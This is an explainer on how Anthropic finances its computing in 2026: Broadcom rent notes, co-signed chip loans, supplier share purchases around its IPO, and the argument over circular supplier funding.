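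But Anthropic has to repay this money through rent, which it needs cash to pay even if revenue is lower than expected. Several suppliers and a group of banks have also offered to help with the rent, on varying terms.

### Paying Broadcom with a promise

Broadcom has made the largest offer. Under a contract that took effect on 31 March 2026, it agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes instead of rent for equipment. This is supplier financing, in which a company lends money to its customer or buys the customer's shares.

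If Anthropic owes Broadcom $1 billion for a quarter's use of the equipment, it can pay with a note for that amount. According to Rijo, Anthropic can use the notes only for this rent and can't exchange them for cash. Broadcom charges 9 percent interest a year and adds it to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it. The first addition is $22.5 million, and later ones are larger because Broadcom also charges interest on the interest already added. The debt reaches $1.09 billion after one year and $1.56 billion after five. Anthropic then owes the larger amount, unless the note has turned into shares.

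The lease is worth $125.2 billion over five years, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters article published by KSL. The $42 billion in notes could cover about a third of that, or about 20 months' rent at the average rate. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount and left every note outstanding for five years, it would have to repay about $65.5 billion.

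Anthropic told investors that it didn't expect to sell any notes before the IPO. With almost $250 billion in hand, it has little reason to sell any now, since its savings earn much less than 9 percent. The notes are mainly useful as a reserve for a bad year.

The notes may be hard to use if things go very badly. The interest rate rises to 13 percent on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and at that rate a $1 billion debt grows to $1.90 billion in five years. Anthropic warned, according to KSL, that some defaults could make much of the lease payable at once and limit its ability to pay with notes. In April it had to deposit cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more.

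### Loans with a co-signer

Lenders have mostly wanted a financially stronger company to back Anthropic's obligations, an arrangement Semafor compared to parents co-signing the lease on a first apartment. Broadcom provided that backing in the June chip financing, which Epoch AI divides into three classes of debt.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
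| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B lenders have to rely on whatever is left.

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. That difference comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats it as the most Broadcom's support could be worth, because the A2 lenders also get their money back sooner.

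Anthropic's secrecy made the unsupported debt harder to sell. Some lenders declined to buy it because they hadn't seen detailed accounts, according to people who spoke to Semafor in June. The listing has since removed that obstacle.

A co-signer doesn't always make debt cheap. The loan for the Lake Mariner buildings has an interest rate of 7.75 percent even with Google's backing. In return for that backing, Google received the right to acquire shares in TeraWulf.

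Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced the $63 billion financing on 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus. A new company will use the money to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the banks are arranging the loans with first claim on the equipment, and Blackstone has committed money with a second claim. Broadcom is again supporting the lenders with first claim, this time by backing the equipment's later resale value.

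Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the deal proved "that there is capital available to finance such growth". Broadcom sells the chips, so Tan is not a neutral judge, but Epoch AI had already argued in August that a shortage of financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, since lenders had backed a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

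This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't need an IPO to get its data centers built, but much weaker evidence that lenders trusted Anthropic on its own, because only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion in June came without Broadcom's support. The October lenders also knew that a large share sale was coming. Three of the four, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley, were among its underwriters.

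Anthropic's bank credit line is more flexible but small by comparison. At the end of September, $14.7 billion of it appeared to be unused, so its limit was presumably at least that much. That amount would cover about two and a half months of the first year's commitments.

### What the suppliers promised to invest

Google agreed in March to buy about $10.0 billion of non-voting shares and to provide up to $20 billion more on request until December 2030. Zinner reports that the extra money depends on conditions in some of Anthropic's other computing contracts and on its revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the money tied to the revenue targets. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded those targets, but it blacked them out in the published contracts.

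Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of the same shares under an April agreement. It promised up to $20 billion more at the time, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, but the October filing lists $15 billion. The $5 billion Amazon put into the May funding round probably explains the difference. Amazon will provide the rest in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their commercial agreements.

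Amazon had invested a total of $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That included loans, $6.2 billion of which had not been converted into shares by October because conversion would have put Amazon over a limit of 12 percent of the company. Anthropic pays no interest on the loans, but Amazon can recover the money by deducting it from bills it owes Anthropic. Some of the loans became shares at the IPO, which took Amazon's stake to 14.6 percent, so presumably Amazon has waived the limit, as its contract allows, or the contract measures ownership differently.

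In November 2025, Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia pledged up to $10 billion. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones.

These conditions make the money more useful for expansion than for emergencies. Amazon and AMD pay as Anthropic takes more of their capacity, but taking more capacity also raises Anthropic's bills. Google can withhold money if Anthropic's revenue falls short, which is when Anthropic would need it most.

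### The $26 billion private placement

Seven companies bought shares alongside the IPO: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, which belongs to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Each committed separately, and none had to pay unless the IPO went ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

The suppliers had agreed to buy $26.0 billion of shares before Anthropic set the price. At $74, the middle of the first price range, that would have bought about 351 million shares. Strong demand from other investors raised the final price to $83, so the suppliers received 313 million, about 38 million fewer.

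The suppliers received Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as the shares sold to the public but generally no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders as "primarily strategic business partners". The shares usually convert to ordinary voting stock when a holder sells them to an unconnected buyer, so the suppliers can sell on the public market without finding someone who wants non-voting shares.

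Anthropic already had a conditional right to nearly half of the $26.0 billion. Google's purchase of about $10 billion reduced its remaining promise from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward its earlier promise of up to $5 billion. Zinner explains that AMD won't owe more when Anthropic meets the milestones for the first $2.5 billion, because AMD has already paid that amount.

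That leaves about $13.5 billion of new money. Broadcom supplied around $1 billion of it, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Micron and TSMC Partners supplied the other $12.5 billion. The new amount would be smaller if Microsoft or Nvidia were also fulfilling old promises, though Zinner mentions such promises only for Google and AMD.

Anthropic still gained from the exchange, because it now has in cash the $12.5 billion that had depended on revenue and chip deliveries. But the listing and the placement together increased the money available to it by about $105 billion, not $117.6 billion.

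### Is the money going in a circle?

Critics of these deals say that suppliers are paying for their own sales. pq-cybarg's *The Second Ring of the AI Funding Web* (2026), an unsigned web page, describes a simple version in which a cloud company invests cash in Anthropic, Anthropic spends it on that company's services, and the cloud company reports the payment as revenue. The cloud company then has its cash back and owns shares in Anthropic, so in effect it has accepted shares as payment for computing power.

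When a supplier invests in Anthropic, its money helps to create its own sales, which can then be mistaken for evidence of demand. This isn't necessarily dishonest, and the supplier still has to buy chips and electricity. But if Anthropic failed, the supplier would lose both a customer and an investment. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co, quoted by KSL, worried about "quite a concentrated bet" on the revenues of two AI companies.

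Rising share prices can make the effect larger. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pretax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter, including $12.3 billion because a funding round raised Anthropic's value, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of September, Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion, about thirteen times what it had invested and more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend with it. These gains raise Amazon's reported profits without bringing in cash.

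The size of these gains is uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion, or $15.7 billion less. The two companies may reasonably use different methods.

Defenders reply that the data centers are real and that customers pay to use them. Anthropic's accounts support this. In the first nine months of 2026, it had about $33.3 billion of revenue and spent $18.8 billion on compute. Some of the revenue came from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which use Claude themselves or build it into their products. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue. Even if all five were suppliers, revenue from other customers would have been about $25 billion, well above what Anthropic spent on compute.

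Anthropic also had most of its investors' money left, so very little of the suppliers' cash can have returned to them yet. And much of the money for Broadcom's equipment comes from outside lenders, who expect to be repaid in cash. But insiders and outsiders overlap somewhat. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, points out that in the June deal the investment firm Apollo set up the company that owns the chips, agreed to take that company's first losses and bought some of its safest debt.

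So the charge is a poor description of Anthropic in 2026, but it could become more accurate. If revenue stalled in 2028 and Anthropic began paying its rent with notes, Broadcom would be financing the rent it earned. The lenders who paid for the equipment would still want cash, and Broadcom or a financing partner would presumably have to supply it.

### Using this money instead of an IPO

On paper, Anthropic could draw on nearly $97 billion from its suppliers and banks before the listing. The table shows the maximum amounts before and after the sale.

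| Source | Before the listing | After the listing | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $20.0 billion | $10.0 billion | Revenue targets and terms in other computing contracts |
| Amazon | $15.0 billion | $15.0 billion | Capacity milestones |
| AMD | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion | Chip delivery and deployment |
| Broadcom notes | $42.0 billion | $42.0 billion | Only for equipment rent |
| Bank credit line | About $14.7 billion | About $14.7 billion, if still unused | Repayment to the banks |
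| Total | About $96.7 billion | About $84.2 billion | |

These amounts would have covered a moderate shortfall, such as the $57 billion Anthropic would lack by the end of 2030 if growth were 10 percent a year. The Broadcom notes and the promises from Amazon and AMD add up to $62 billion, so Anthropic could have covered that shortfall without Google. But more than half of the $62 billion would be debt growing at 9 percent a year, and Anthropic would still have to replace its oldest chips.

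If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, the shortfall would be about $110 billion, more than the full $96.7 billion from suppliers and lenders. Google would probably be entitled to withhold its $20 billion by then, and a missed payment could cut off the Broadcom notes.

If Anthropic had stayed private, its suppliers might have offered it more money, as Amazon and Nvidia did for OpenAI. But ownership limits would have complicated a similar deal. Google can hold up to 14.99 percent of Anthropic and had 13.4 percent after the offering, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. At the IPO price, it could have bought only about $28 billion more in new shares before reaching the limit. Amazon was already above its own limit.

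Unless Google and Amazon waive these limits, any money they put in beyond them remains an interest-free loan. Anthropic may have to repay these loans, but it never has to repay its shareholders. Selling shares therefore protects it better against several years of weak revenue, even though it means giving up part of the company.

### Taking money from competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, offer Claude to their own cloud customers and develop competing models (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Nvidia also invests in Anthropic and makes many of the chips it uses, but it isn't a direct rival in frontier models.

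Customers who bought through the three cloud companies' marketplaces supplied about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic has direct contracts with these customers, but it could still replace an investor more easily than a company that both supplies its chips and brings in customers.

Google's funding creates a conflict of interest. If many businesses switched from Claude to Google's Gemini, Anthropic might miss its revenue targets, and Google could then defer its investment while earning more from the customers Anthropic had lost. There is no sign that Google has used its rights this way, and Zinner cautions against inferring from such rights that any supplier has pressured Anthropic.

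Broadcom supplies the equipment, collects the rent and may finance the equipment too, though it doesn't sell a rival to Claude. Anthropic told investors that these roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to computing power.

Broadcom needs Anthropic too, so it has good reason to keep Anthropic in business. According to trend's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chip-Anmietung* (2026), an Austrian news report, Anthropic is likely to provide about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027. Broadcom expects about $115 billion of AI chip revenue in that financial year, so Anthropic's share would be around $38 billion.

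The cloud companies, which also compete with Anthropic, depend on its orders much less than Broadcom does. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the average yearly value of each supply contract as a share of the supplier's revenue. The share was 39 percent for Broadcom, 4.1 percent for Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1 percent for Microsoft and 1.5 percent for Amazon. Amazon and Google would still lose a great deal as shareholders if Anthropic failed, which probably makes them more patient than their sales figures alone would suggest.

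Supplier money also tends to keep Anthropic with the same suppliers. Anthropic can use Broadcom's notes only to pay Broadcom, and it gets more money from Amazon or AMD by taking more of their capacity. But it can spend the $91.6 billion from the public offering on whichever chips turn out to be best, including those of a company that has never invested in Anthropic.
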